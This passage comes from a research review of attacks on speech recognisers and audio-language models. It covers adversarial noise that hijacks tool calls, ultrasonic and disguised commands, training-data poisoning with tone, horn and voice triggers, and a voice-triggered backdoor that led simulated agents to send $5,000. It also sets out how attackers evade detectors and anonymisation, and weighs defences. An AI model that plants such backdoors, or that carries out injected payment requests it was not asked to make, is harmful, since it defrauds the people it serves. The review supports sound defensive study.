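The smart speaker scene was not tested. The researchers sent audio files to the commercial services through an API, the interface that other programs use to reach a model, so the sound never passed through a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone, and no wake word was needed. The paper lists tests on phones and smart speakers as future work. It also reports no test of the compression that podcast and video sites apply to sound. Access to bank accounts was not tested either, since none of the four tools handled money.

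Futurism correctly explains that the attackers needed the model's parameters. It also quotes Meng Chen, the lead author, as saying that the signal takes half an hour to prepare and then works whatever the user says, which is consistent with the results. But Rzeczpospolita's claim that the attack carries over easily to commercial systems is hard to reconcile with success rates as low as 14%.

### Playing the noise aloud

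A study published two months earlier, at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, did test playback through the air. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland described attacks on Qwen2-Audio, for which they had full access to the model.

The team made two- or four-second bursts of noise that caused the model to write a chosen phrase. The three phrases were "Hey Qwen" alone, "Hey Qwen" with a command to delete calendar events, and "Hey Qwen" with a command to send money. When the team gave the model the noise as a file, it wrote the chosen phrase every time. They then played noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model.

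Noise optimised only for files never worked after playback. The team therefore altered the noise at random during optimisation, as earlier researchers had done with simulated rooms. Combining a time shift with random background noise did not help. Combining a time shift with the removal of random frequency bands raised success to 70%, and using all three changes raised it to 100%.

The 100% success rate covers ten runs of the model with different random choices, not ten rooms or ten phones. The paper does not give the distance between the laptop and the phone, or the phrase used for these figures, though the follow-up tests used "Hey Qwen".

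Sadasivan and colleagues describe this as a way to wake an assistant and give it orders. But the model only wrote the words and had no tools to act on them. Making it write "Hey Qwen" would also not affect the separate wake-word detector in a product such as Siri. The researchers acknowledge that their test leaves out wake-word detection and any password check on payments.

The researchers also tried to stop the model from understanding its user. In tests with audio files, their noise caused about 55 word errors for every 100 words of speech, compared with 21 for random noise of similar loudness. The noise also caused errors when played through the air, where "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" became "Peter, look at the front of this dino." This attack is better suited to disruption than to theft, because an owner would quickly notice that something was wrong.

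The EACL study shows that an adversarial sound can still work when a phone's microphone picks it up, and AudioHijack shows that such a sound can lead to a tool call regardless of what the user asked. Neither study tests both in one experiment.

### Commands spoken under the user's voice

A third study, *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that does not need the model's parameters, in which someone nearby plays a command while the owner is talking to an AI agent. The command is real speech that the attacker disguises. Some versions use ultrasound, some distort the voice until it resembles background noise, and others stay audible but are sped up or spoken in a dialect or language the owner may not understand. The attacker also makes the command louder and words it like an update to the current task, so that the model prioritizes it over the owner's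 request.

The researchers generated 2,160 attack recordings, covering ten methods and eight situations, and tested 11 models in a simulated environment that logged their tool calls. The attacks succeeded in 69.1% of attempts on average against Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger commercial model than any in the AudioHijack tests. The team had no access to its parameters. But they tested a preview version without the rest of Google's assistant, and they caution that their logs do not prove that a real product would carry out the same action.

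They also tried selected attacks on a phone on sale in China, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with human volunteers. They report that the attacks worked and that people found some of the commands hard to notice or understand, but they describe their physical tests as evidence about particular cases. The ten methods also include speech that anyone in the room can hear. The evidence for stealth is therefore weaker than for AudioHijack, but the evidence of a threat to real devices is stronger.

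### Warnings, self-checks and inspection of the model

Chen and colleagues adapted several defences to their attack and tested them, mostly without success.

The first defence was a warning in the model's instructions, with examples of a normal exchange and a hijacked one. It reduced the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours, but helped more against refusals and phishing links. Sadasivan's team similarly told Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, and their attack still worked every time. A warning adds more text to the model's input, and AudioHijack optimises the recording to compete with other text for the model's attention.

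The second defence asked the model to compare its reply with the user's request. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. At 20 requests a day, a household would get a false alarm almost daily. The check almost always missed attacks that made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing, because those replies look like ordinary failures. It was better at spotting openly malicious replies. The effect of about 7% that Rzeczpospolita reports for both warnings and checks of the user's intent applies only to the warnings.

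Two other defences disturbed the audio and measured how much the model's output changed. The researchers scored them by the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal recording, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hiding some of the audio tokens scored between 0.71 and 0.85. The other defence, WaveGuard, normally compares transcripts before and after distorting the sound. An audio-language model doesn't necessarily produce a transcript, so the researchers compared the probabilities behind its replies instead. This version scored below 0.6 with every distortion they tried, and they say the probabilities fluctuate too much to be a good signal.

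Distorting the sound worked much better for Sadasivan's team, although they measured whether the attack still succeeded and did not try to detect it. Changing the sample rate of the recorded noise stopped the attack every time, as did EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio. Ordinary noise reduction worked only at full strength, and at 75% strength the attack still succeeded every time. The two studies used different kinds of alteration, so these results do not show that compression would stop AudioHijack. The EACL researchers also expect an informed attacker to include such distortions when optimising the attack.

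The most successful detector was a simple classifier trained on patterns in the model's attention weights. AudioHijack works by drawing the model's attention to the audio, which leaves a recognisable pattern in these weights. The classifier caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

The researchers then lowered the floor on attention to make recordings designed to evade the detector. It caught only 69% of these attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. If an attack works 90% of the time and the detector is equally likely to catch successful and failed attempts, about 6 attempts in 100 would succeed unnoticed before the change and about 25 afterwards. On these numbers, the trade-off favours the attacker. The detector also needs access to the model's internal weights, so a developer who rents a model through an API could not run it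 without the provider's help.

Liu and colleagues propose a defence against their own attack that separates the overlapping voices and checks whether the instruction came from the same speaker as the rest of the request. The owner doesn't have to enrol a voice in advance. They report up to 96% accuracy, with more false alarms when many people are talking. The defence would have little to detect in an AudioHijack attack, which adds no second voice.

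Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation protected the calendar better than the warnings did in the team's other tests, though nobody had designed the requests as a defence against this attack. They appeared only some of the time, and the attackers had not tried to suppress them. An application could remove both weaknesses by requiring the owner's approval before it sends any email, regardless of the audio the model receives.

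## Poisoned recordings that teach a model to obey a sound

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can teach it to treat a particular sound, such as a plain tone or a car horn, as a command. Playing that sound may then be enough to hijack the model. Without access to the training data, the attacker has to calculate an alteration to a recording or find a way to play a spoken command to the finished model.

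### Eighty clips with a tone and a false label

In *Can You Hear It?* (2021), Koffas, Conti and colleagues planted backdoors in small models that recognise single words. They used two versions of Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings, one with 21,312 clips of ten words and the other with 58,252 clips of 30 words. They added a 21 kHz tone to a few training clips and labelled all of these clips "off" in the ten-word version and "on" in the 30-word version, whatever the speaker had said.

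Training adjusts a model to reduce its total loss. With poisoned clips in the data, the total is

Σ ℓ(x, y) + Σ ℓ(x + t, y*)

The first sum covers the clean clips x and their true words y. The second covers the poisoned clips, where t is the tone and y* is the attacker's word. The speakers in the poisoned clips say many different words, so only the tone, which is in every poisoned clip and no clean one, helps the model predict y*. A model that answers y* whenever it detects the tone lowers the second sum without raising the first.

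In their main experiments on two convolutional networks, the researchers poisoned at most 80 one-second clips. These made up 0.59% of about four hours of training audio in the ten-word version and 0.21% of about ten hours in the 30-word version. With a tone lasting the whole second, the attack's success rate reached 100%. A 20-millisecond pulse needed about 200 poisoned clips to come close to that. Splitting a short trigger into five pieces spread across the clip also raised the success rate. A third network, which used an attention layer, was harder to poison.

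Ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault. In the 30-word version, the smaller convolutional network recognised 87.6% of clean clips without poisoning and 87.5% with it. The larger network's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, but it varied by more than that between training runs.

### Why the recording has to keep the tone

A recording can hold only frequencies below half its measurement rate, so 44,100 measurements a second is just enough to capture a 21 kHz tone. At 16,000 measurements a second, the rate speech recognisers commonly use, the tone completes about 1.3 cycles between one measurement and the next. A filter normally removes such a tone before conversion, because otherwise it would show up as a false tone at 5 kHz.

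The Speech Commands clips were sampled at 16,000 Hz, which is too low to capture the trigger tone, so Koffas and colleagues first converted the whole dataset to 44,100 Hz. An attacker who can insert only 80 clips could not do that, and the researchers acknowledge that at lower rates the attacker would have to modify the entire training set. They point out that some public speech services accept higher rates, but the Siri wake-word detector that Apple described in 2017 would have discarded the tone.

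To test the backdoor over the air, the team ran a poisoned model on a Huawei phone, in a demonstration app that only displayed the words it recognised. When a laptop played the tone, the backdoor worked reliably only if the phone was right beside the laptop. With home cinema speakers, it worked more than 80% of the time at up to 1 metre. Both results depended on silence, because the tone was too weak to override a person speaking normally. An intruder could therefore insert a word while nobody was talking but could not easily replace the owner's words.

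Attackers can get around the sampling limit because microphones can turn strong ultrasound into lower frequencies, as DolphinAttack demonstrated. Zheng, Li and colleagues used this effect in *The Silent Manipulator* (2023). According to *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024), the sounds they added to the training data imitate what a microphone records when someone plays a particular ultrasonic signal at it. Because these sounds are not themselves ultrasonic, a recogniser with an ordinary sampling rate can learn them as a trigger, which the attacker can later set off without anyone hearing. Microphones distort ultrasound differently, though, so a trigger modelled on one phone may not match what another records.

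*Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) describes triggers that ordinary phones and laptops can play. In tests on wake-word and speaker recognition, it reports attack success rates above 98.2% with audio files and 81.0% in physical conditions. The trigger had less than 45% of the power of the background noise. The wake-word test is closer to a real product, because an assistant's wake-word detector is also a small model with a narrow task.

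### A car horn that becomes a command

Bartolini and colleagues extended this kind of attack from models that recognize single words to Whisper, which can transcribe any sentence. They attacked its smallest version, which has 39 million parameters, during fine-tuning, when a finished model is trained further on a small dataset. In their scenario, the victim wants to control a robotic vehicle by voice and downloads a dataset of spoken instructions. The attacker has made the dataset good enough to attract users and has poisoned part of it.

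Seven people recorded 100 instructions each. After the researchers added noisy copies and held back some recordings for testing, they had 1,700 training clips. To poison a clip, they joined an everyday sound to its beginning or end and added a command to its transcript. The sounds were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, and a forklift's reversing alarm with two or three beeps. The commands included "Shut down", "Turn left" and "Move forward and stop". The rest of the transcript stayed correct, so Whisper learned to transcribe the speech and add a command that nobody had spoken.

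At a poisoning rate of 5%, or 85 clips, the average success rate was about 90% when the sound came before or after speech. Most of the sounds did nearly as well by themselves, but the hydraulic lift barely reached 60%, perhaps because it resembled the factory noise in the clean training data. Longer commands were not consistently harder to plant. The error rate on clean speech changed by less than half a percentage point.

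A common sound can also set off the backdoor by accident. That suits an attacker who wants to disrupt a workplace, but it could expose the backdoor before a thief has used it. The experiments used only audio files, so it is unclear how well a real horn across a warehouse would trigger the backdoor in Whisper.

### Backdoors in audio-language models

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) poisoned Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o to make each model refuse harmful requests normally but answer them when the audio had a certain feature. Their paper, *Hidden in the Noise*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They built a dataset of 2,000 items covering nine types of harm, including fraud and malware, and poisoned 5% of the training portion, or at most 100 items.

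The trigger could be a property of the speech itself. On the team's own dataset, changes in speaking speed and emotional tone worked every time, and background noise worked 89% of the time on average. Accent worked 51% of the time and volume 5%. With emotion as the trigger, poisoning 3% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Krčo and colleagues use another property of speech, the speaker's identity.

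The accent results are weaker than they look, because the trigger made little difference on AdvBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. The poisoned models complied with 53% of requests that had the trigger, but they refused only 55% of those without it.

This backdoor mainly benefits a user who wants forbidden answers. Lin and colleagues did not test tool calls, so their results don't show whether a change of voice could make an assistant open a lock.

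*Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) examined which part of an audio-language model carries a backdoor. The model tested consisted of an encoder that turns sound into features, a connector that converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. The trigger was a typewriter click lasting 220 milliseconds and about as loud as the speech. Depending on the experiment, it was meant to make the model transcribe the speech as "This is a malicious sentence" or report a particular emotion, gender or age.

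When all three parts were trained on poisoned data, the attacks succeeded 94% to 99% of the time with the team's main encoder. With other encoders, the success rate ranged from 52% to 99%. The transcription attack needed clicks repeated throughout the recording, because one click could not change words far from it. Bartolini's team needed only one sound, probably because they added a phrase to the transcript instead of replacing all of it.

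The encoder mattered most. The transcription attack still worked 96% of the time when only the encoder was trained on poisoned data, but it never worked when only the language model was.

Fortier and colleagues then reused individual poisoned parts and trained the rest of the model on clean data, as a developer might do after unknowingly downloading a poisoned encoder. The model never produced the false transcript. The gender and age backdoors also failed, but the poisoned encoder still made the model report anger in 63.5% of attempts. The researchers suspect that the results differ because clean transcripts clearly contradict the malicious sentence, while the same voice can plausibly sound angry or afraid. The transcription result is more relevant to spoken commands and is reassuring, but the team used a simple attack and did not try to make the backdoor survive clean training.

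### Removing the trigger or the poison

A filter that blocks frequencies above the audible range would stop the 21 kHz tone. Koffas and colleagues also suggest mixing an incoming recording with several others. The model's answer would normally change from one mixture to the next, but a backdoored model would keep outputting the attacker's chosen word. They did not test either defence.

Everyday sounds need a different kind of filter, such as a voice-activity detector, which estimates whether each short stretch of a recording contains speech. Bartolini and colleagues used one called Silero to remove stretches without detected speech before passing the recording to Whisper. In tests on models with 2% poisoned data, this stopped nearly all attacks that used the finger snap or the hydraulic lift. The car horn and the reversing alarms were harder to remove when they followed speech or when people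 were talking in the background. In the worst case, a horn after a spoken sentence, the attack's success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. The detector's estimate for each stretch depends partly on earlier sound, so the researchers suspect that it kept detecting speech after the speaker had stopped.

The detector also removed some genuine speech. Whisper's word error rate rose from 1% to 4% or 5% at the settings the team recommends, and to 9.5% at the strictest setting.

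Lin and colleagues tested the same detector. They also tried Fine-Mixing, which combines the poisoned model's parameters with those of a clean model. The table gives average attack success across their three models:

| Trigger | No defence | Voice-activity detector | Fine-Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking speed | 100% | 83% | 61% |
| Emotion | 100% | 76% | 2% |
| Background noise | 89% | 1% | 31% |
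| Accent | 51% | 42% | 34% |
| Volume | 5% | 4% | 0% |

The detector can remove noise, but it is meant to keep speech, and a trigger in the way a person speaks is part of that speech. Fine-Mixing removed most of the emotion backdoor but badly damaged Qwen2.5-Omni, which then gave irrelevant or invented replies. The model had previously refused most harmful requests that didn't contain a trigger, but after Fine-Mixing it refused no more than 22% of them.

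Developers can also look for poisoned clips before training. Fortier and colleagues tested a method that sorts all the samples with the same label into two groups according to the model's internal activity, in the hope that the poisoned ones will form their own group. The samples mostly separated by the speaker's gender instead. Sorting them into four groups did isolate the poisoned samples, but the researchers found that number by trial and error and, unlike a developer, already knew which samples were poisoned.

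In *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025) tried to protect systems that identify people by voice. They simulated two attacks. One raised the pitch of a person's recordings and hid a short high tone under the speech as a trigger. The other replaced half of a victim's recordings with the attacker's, so that the system might accept the attacker as the victim. Each attack affected 5% of the accounts. The defence first checks for unusual pitch and high-frequency energy, then uses a neural network to classify each account.

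With the defence, the trigger attack succeeded 4% of the time on one dataset, 11% on another and 15% on the two combined. The researchers compare these rates with 95% to 100% without the defence, but those figures come from an earlier paper that used shorter recordings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using the defence. On VoxCeleb, one of the two datasets, the neural network classified about 5% of legitimate accounts as poisoned. If one account in 1,000 were poisoned, the network would flag about 50 legitimate accounts for each poisoned one. The first check also looks for the kind of high-pitched trigger that the team planted, so an attacker could try a different kind.

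### Who could poison the data?

Most of these experiments needed only a small amount of altered data, but they assume different kinds of access. An attacker who can only insert clips has to get them past the developer's selection, labelling and audio conversion, and may never find out whether the model learned the trigger. An attacker who controls the training run can choose the sampling rate, use as much poisoned data as necessary and test the backdoor before delivering the model. Koffas and colleagues mention both possibilities and give an outside company that trains models for customers as an example of the second.

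Crowd-sourced collections are the easiest for strangers to contribute to. Koffas's team note that volunteers often both record and check the clips. A volunteer checking a clip would not hear a 21 kHz tone but should notice a recording of "yes" labelled "off", so the attacker would have to get around the check or use a clean-label attack, which keeps the labels correct. Audio compression could also remove the tone, since MP3 files had already failed to carry near-ultrasound commands to Siri.

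A company that sells recordings supplies both the sound and the transcript, so a dishonest supplier or employee could alter them together. The same is true of a free dataset, as in Bartolini's scenario. Random checks of the transcripts might catch the fraud, but if 0.2% of the clips were poisoned, a buyer who checked 100 would have only about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them.

A customer whose recordings help to improve an assistant has less control, because the company normally decides what the transcript says. A false label would have to come from the company's transcribers or software, or from a correction the customer was allowed to make. Outsiders can also attack voice matching. Mohammadi and colleagues list an attack that injects ultrasound while someone is enrolling a voice.

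It is uncertain how much poisoned data an attack on a large model would need. According to Bartolini and colleagues, Whisper was originally trained on more than half a million hours of speech, and 0.2% of that would be over 1,000 hours. But the attacker may not need a fixed share. Koffas's team used the same numbers of poisoned clips in two datasets, one almost three times the size of the other, and saw no significant difference between them. This hints that the number of clips matters more than the percentage, but neither dataset was close to the size of a commercial one. Either way, fine-tuning on a small downloaded dataset is easier to attack.

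A keyword model is a reasonable stand-in for a wake-word detector but a poor one for a whole assistant. The model in the Android test chose from ten words, and the app had none of an assistant's safeguards, such as a wake word or requests for confirmation. The Whisper results show that a larger model can learn the same kind of association, but not that a poisoned clip would pass a commercial developer's data checks and still have an effect after later rounds of clean training.

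None of these studies documents a poisoned assistant in public use, and in each experiment the researchers poisoned their own copy of a model. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because a backdoored model can pass ordinary accuracy tests and its developer may have no reason to look for the trigger.

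## A backdoor set off by one person's voice

In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues at Imperial College London described a backdoor that activates when one chosen person speaks, whatever that person says. Other people get more or less normal transcripts. A car horn that triggers a backdoor has to sound near the victim's microphone, but with this backdoor the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the victim starts using the model. In the team's most serious test, ordinary recordings of the actor Judi Dench led AI agents to send $5,000 from a simulated bank account.

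### From converted voices to real ones

Earlier attacks had also used voices as triggers, but the attacker had to create those voices artificially. *VSVC* (2022) describes an attack on wake-word models that uses voice conversion, which makes a recording of one person sound like another. Conversion changes the whole utterance, so unlike a 21 kHz tone, this trigger doesn't need a high sampling rate. In *Fake the Real*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2023) attacked models that recognise single commands or identify speakers, and converted speech set off the backdoor about 99% of the time or more. But when they played real speech from the people whose voices they had copied to one of the speaker-recognition models, the speech never set off the backdoor. The model had presumably learned to recognise traces of the conversion software rather than the voice itself.

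Krčo's team needed the target's real voice to set off the backdoor, so they measured success only on real recordings of the target from sessions they had kept out of training.

### Two phases of training

A speech recogniser should produce the same transcript whoever is speaking, so its training gives it little reason to use the speaker's identity. The first phase of the attack supplies a reason. The model practises transcribing audiobooks read by 251 people, and a temporary classifier attached to its encoder has to name the reader. Training reduces the sum of two losses:

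total loss = transcription loss + λ · speaker loss

The constant λ sets how much the second task counts. A change to the encoder that makes the readers easier to tell apart now lowers the total, even if it doesn't improve the transcripts. The attacker then removes the classifier, leaving a model with its original structure and an altered encoder.

The second phase trains the model to link the target's voice to the attacker's text. The training data pairs the target's recordings with false transcripts and other people's recordings with correct ones. As with a sound trigger, the model does best by learning what distinguishes the poisoned clips. Here that is the target's voice, because the attacker has added nothing to the audio.

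The attacker needs little of the target's speech. The team used two minutes of real recordings and added 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. On one model, the attack worked 90.2% of the time with this mix and 72.6% with the real recordings alone. Using four or six minutes of real speech made no noticeable difference.

The first phase matters more for some attacks than for others. When the attacker's text was a fixed phrase, a model that skipped the first phase and trained for longer on the second did just as well, at about 85%, but it made more mistakes on ordinary speech and sometimes produced the phrase for the wrong person. To look for the cause, the team took 16 clips on which only the two-phase model had produced the phrase. They copied the activity of one late encoder layer from that model into the other, which then produced the phrase for 12 of the clips. This is good evidence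 that the backdoor depends on how the altered encoder represents the speaker.

### Why the transcript gives no warning

A transcript contains only words, so a reader can see the attacker's text but can't tell that it appears only when one person talks. A developer who chose a cascade to check the transcript would be checking text that the backdoor had already changed. Filters on the incoming sound don't help much either, because the voice-activity detector that removed finger snaps would find only speech here and have nothing to remove.

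In most of the tests, the model replaced the target's words with "I am hacked", which any reader would question. The team also trained a model to keep what Dench said but reverse its meaning by adding or removing a "not". Somebody would have to listen to the recording to discover a missing "not". The reversal worked on 35% of the clips in which it was possible. An unpoisoned model scored 3.4% on the same measure because the team had to use another model's imperfect transcripts as the reference.

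Without the first phase, this version's success rate fell sharply to 12.6%, probably because the model has to combine the speaker's identity with the grammar of each sentence. The reversed sentences also raised the model's word error rate on FLEURS, a collection of ordinary speech, from 6.7% to 19.7%.

### How often it works, and on whom

The main tests used the fixed phrase and Dench's voice. The team attacked several models, including Whisper-medium and NVIDIA's recogniser Parakeet. They trained each model three times with different random choices, and the table gives the averages. The last three columns show word error rates on ordinary speech before and after the attack.

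| Model | Dench's clips | Other people's clips | LibriSpeech | FLEURS | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 3.5% to 4.2% | 6.7% to 13.2% | 12.5% to 16.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 2.4% to 3.1% | 9.2% to 10.3% | 13.1% to 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 3.5% to 3.9% | 5.9% to 30.9% | 13.8% to 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 5.8% to 1.9% | 9.9% to 26.3% | 12.9% to 10.4% |

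LibriSpeech is the least informative of the three collections, because the first phase trains on other recordings from it. On FLEURS, the attack nearly doubled Whisper's errors. Bartolini's team had planted a backdoor triggered by a car horn in a smaller Whisper model while changing its error rate by less than half a percentage point, so the voice backdoor is easier to notice for anyone who compares the model with the original. The backdoor was more obvious in the two Qwen audio-language models. They produced "I am hacked" for 26% and 19% of the FLEURS utterances, although Dench spoke none of them.

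Results differed widely between training runs. Whisper averaged 90.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. No run can exceed 100%, so the worst must have been about 74%. An attacker could train several copies and release the best one.

Dench was also the easiest target. With four other actors, the average success rate on Whisper-medium was 50% for Dev Patel, 53% for Naomi Watts, 62% for Ryan Gosling and 68% for Michael Sheen. The rates varied more on Parakeet, from 38% for Sheen to 81% for Patel. Success rates were higher on a larger version of Whisper, at 71% to 96% for the same four people, and averaged between 18% and 32% on the four audio-language models the team tried.

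A backdoor meant for one person can go off for someone who sounds similar. For each target, the team used a speaker-recognition model to select the 16 people with the closest voices. Whisper-medium produced the phrase for 10.9% of the clips from Watts's group and 2.8% of those from Dench's. Whisper-large produced it for Dench almost every time, but also for 7.2% of the clips from her group. Sheen's backdoor almost never misfired. Relatives often sound alike, so one could trigger the backdoor by accident and reveal it to the household, though the team did not test families.

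Adding noise at 10 dB did little to protect the target, lowering the success rate for Dench on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 81.4%. Moderate room echo lowered it to 83.5%. Limiting the sound to the frequencies of a telephone call, 300 to 3,400 Hz, cut it to 53.2%, presumably because some distinguishing features of her voice lie outside that range. But the standard deviation for telephone sound was 49 points, which is possible only if the backdoor worked almost every time in one run and almost never in another. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any particular poisoned model would behave on a phone line.

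### The $5,000 transfer

For the bank test, the researchers trained Whisper-medium and the smaller Qwen model to add a request for a $5,000 transfer whenever they transcribed Dench's speech. They passed the transcripts to four language-model agents: OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each agent could use the tools of a simulated bank, adapted from a collection of sabotage tests called SHADE-Arena. The agents had no hidden instructions to do harm. A program checked whether the transfer had gone through, so nobody had to judge the agent's reply.

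The attack has to succeed twice. Whisper added the instruction to 93.2% of 190 clips of Dench, and Qwen to 77.4%. The researchers then gave each agent up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each training run and counted how many led to a transfer. For Whisper and Opus, the chance that a sentence from Dench would end in a payment is

P(instruction added) × P(transfer, if added) = 0.932 × 0.823 ≈ 0.77

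The same multiplication gives the combined rates for the other pairs:

| Agent | Transfers from altered Whisper transcripts | Combined | Transfers from altered Qwen transcripts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 77% | 76.0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 66% | 70.8% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 53% | 94.8% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 45% | 48.9% | 38% |

The combined rates are estimates, because the agents saw only a sample of the altered transcripts and both stages varied between runs. GPT-4o's results varied especially widely with Whisper's transcripts, with a standard deviation of 41 points. All the insertion and transfer rates above come from the paper's results section and do not match its abstract, which gives 96.9% for adding the instruction and "up to 87.5%" for carrying it out. The second figure is lower than the 94.8% reported in the results for GPT-4o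 with Qwen.

A thief could succeed even with a low success rate per request. If a harder voice and a more cautious agent cut the combined rate to 25%, ten independent spoken requests would still produce at least one transfer 94% of the time. False positives work against the thief, because Whisper also added the instruction to 1.7% of other people's clips. If the target's colleagues gave the same system 60 commands a day, about one transcript a day would contain an unexplained payment request.

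The agents received the instruction where the user's own words normally go, so the request seemed to come "straight from the user" (Help Net Security, *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000*, 2026). A developer can at least try to counter an ordinary prompt injection by making the model distrust the material that carries the instruction, but here the agent would have to distrust its user.

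### Retraining on clean speech

The simplest defence is to train the suspect model a little further on recordings with correct transcripts. Krčo and colleagues tried this with three datasets and two targets, Patel and Watts. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked afterwards.

| Model and target | Before | VoxPopuli | Celebrity speech without the target | Celebrity speech including the target |
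|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Retraining Whisper removed the backdoor almost completely, even when the new data contained no speech from the target. A developer could therefore protect a recogniser without knowing whose voice the attacker had chosen. Retraining Qwen worked reliably only when the data included the target's speech, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no way of knowing whose speech to include. The researchers do not know why Watts's backdoor survived retraining better than Patel's.

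Fortier and colleagues found a similar weakness in transcription backdoors. Adding the trigger to a clip sharply changed the features that their poisoned encoder produced. After they trained the next component on clean data, it passed on almost the same features with and without the trigger.

Retraining may work less well against an attacker who prepares for it, which Krčo's team did not try to do. In Ye's earlier experiments, retraining on clean data halved the attack's success rate on a command recogniser but had little effect on a speaker-recognition model, even after 20 passes through the data. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes text models that behave normally until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data, which switches on a hidden behaviour. Nobody appears to have built a speech recogniser that does this, but if someone did, retraining it as recommended would activate the attack.

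### Disguising the speaker

Another defence is voice anonymisation, which changes the voice before the recording reaches the model. It is meant to hide who is speaking while keeping the words intelligible. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition whose entrants also had to preserve the speaker's emotion, which call centres might want to analyse.

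Krčo and colleagues tested two existing methods. One, called McAdams, shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but doesn't change its rhythm or intonation. On Whisper-medium, it reduced the backdoor's success rate to 7.3% for Patel and 3.4% for Watts. The other, ASR-BN, generates new speech in a different voice, which reduced the success rate to almost zero.

The protection largely disappeared when the attacker anticipated it. The researchers added anonymised clips of the target to the second phase of training, again with false transcripts. On Whisper, the backdoor then worked on 74% of Patel's McAdams clips and 99% of Watts's, and on 64% and 53% of their ASR-BN clips. On Qwen, the rates were between 84% and 97%. Some of these rates are higher than those for the same people's undisguised speech, so the models may have learned to respond partly to the anonymising software. Testing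 anonymised speech from other people would show whether they had, but the paper gives no false-positive rate for it.

Independent evidence indicates that anonymised speech still carries traces of the speaker. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), teams tried to match anonymised recordings to known speakers, using systems trained on speech from the same anonymisers. The organisers measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject speakers equally often. Random guessing would score 50%. The best teams cut this rate by 25% to 44% compared with the organisers' own attack. The organisers concluded that they had overestimated the protection, although the best anonymisers still kept the error rate above 25%. If a purpose-built system can find these traces, a backdoored encoder may be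 able to as well.

### Who could carry it out

To carry out the attack, someone must control the model's fine-tuning. A thief who has only a victim's name and some recordings cannot use it against a recogniser that Apple or Amazon trains and runs itself. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger and uses it unchanged is much more exposed. Help Net Security advises such companies to find out where the model came from and compare it with the original version before relying on it.

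An attacker who can only supply training data can't carry out the first phase, because it also changes what the model is trained to do. The second phase alone was enough for a fixed phrase. But the team repeated the target's clips many times in the training mix, so the result doesn't show that a few clips in a large collection would work.

Five voices are also too few to estimate the risk to an average person. All five belong to well-known actors in the same collection of celebrity speech, and the team used only one voice-cloning program. Two minutes of audio is easy to find for a politician or a chief executive, and for many private people who post videos. It is unknown whether their voices would behave like Dench's or like Patel's. The experiments do show that a person's natural speech can trigger a backdoor, and that the method isn't limited to one voice or one model.

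### Confirming through another channel

A spoken confirmation might fail because the answer goes through the same compromised recogniser. If the assistant asks Dench whether to send $5,000 and she says "don't send it", her voice activates the backdoor again. A model trained to reverse meanings could transcribe her refusal as "do send it", and one trained to add a payment request could add the request again.

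Help Net Security goes beyond the paper and recommends confirming payments through another channel. The bank could send a notice to the owner's phone showing the recipient and the amount, and hold the money until the owner taps to approve. The owner could then decline a payment that nobody asked for without knowing that the recogniser is faulty or that such attacks exist.

This confirmation works only if the bank takes the details from the pending payment, because the assistant's summary could repeat the false transcript. The agent must also be unable to approve the request, so the bank can't send a code to an inbox the agent can read. Owners who approve every notice out of habit would lose the benefit. Confirmation also protects only actions. If a poisoned recogniser removes a "not" from meeting minutes, there is no payment to hold, and the false sentence stays in the record until somebody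 checks it against the audio.

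## Light Commands and Alexa versus Alexa: doors, purchases and calls

Many of the experiments described so far ended when a model accepted a forged command or made a simulated payment. Two studies of commercial smart speakers examined what a forged command could do in a real home. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) used a laser to send commands to microphones and examined the locks, garage doors and cars that owners link to an assistant. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) made Amazon Echo devices obey commands played through their own loudspeakers, and used them to place calls, buy things and change a calendar.

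### Why a microphone responds to light

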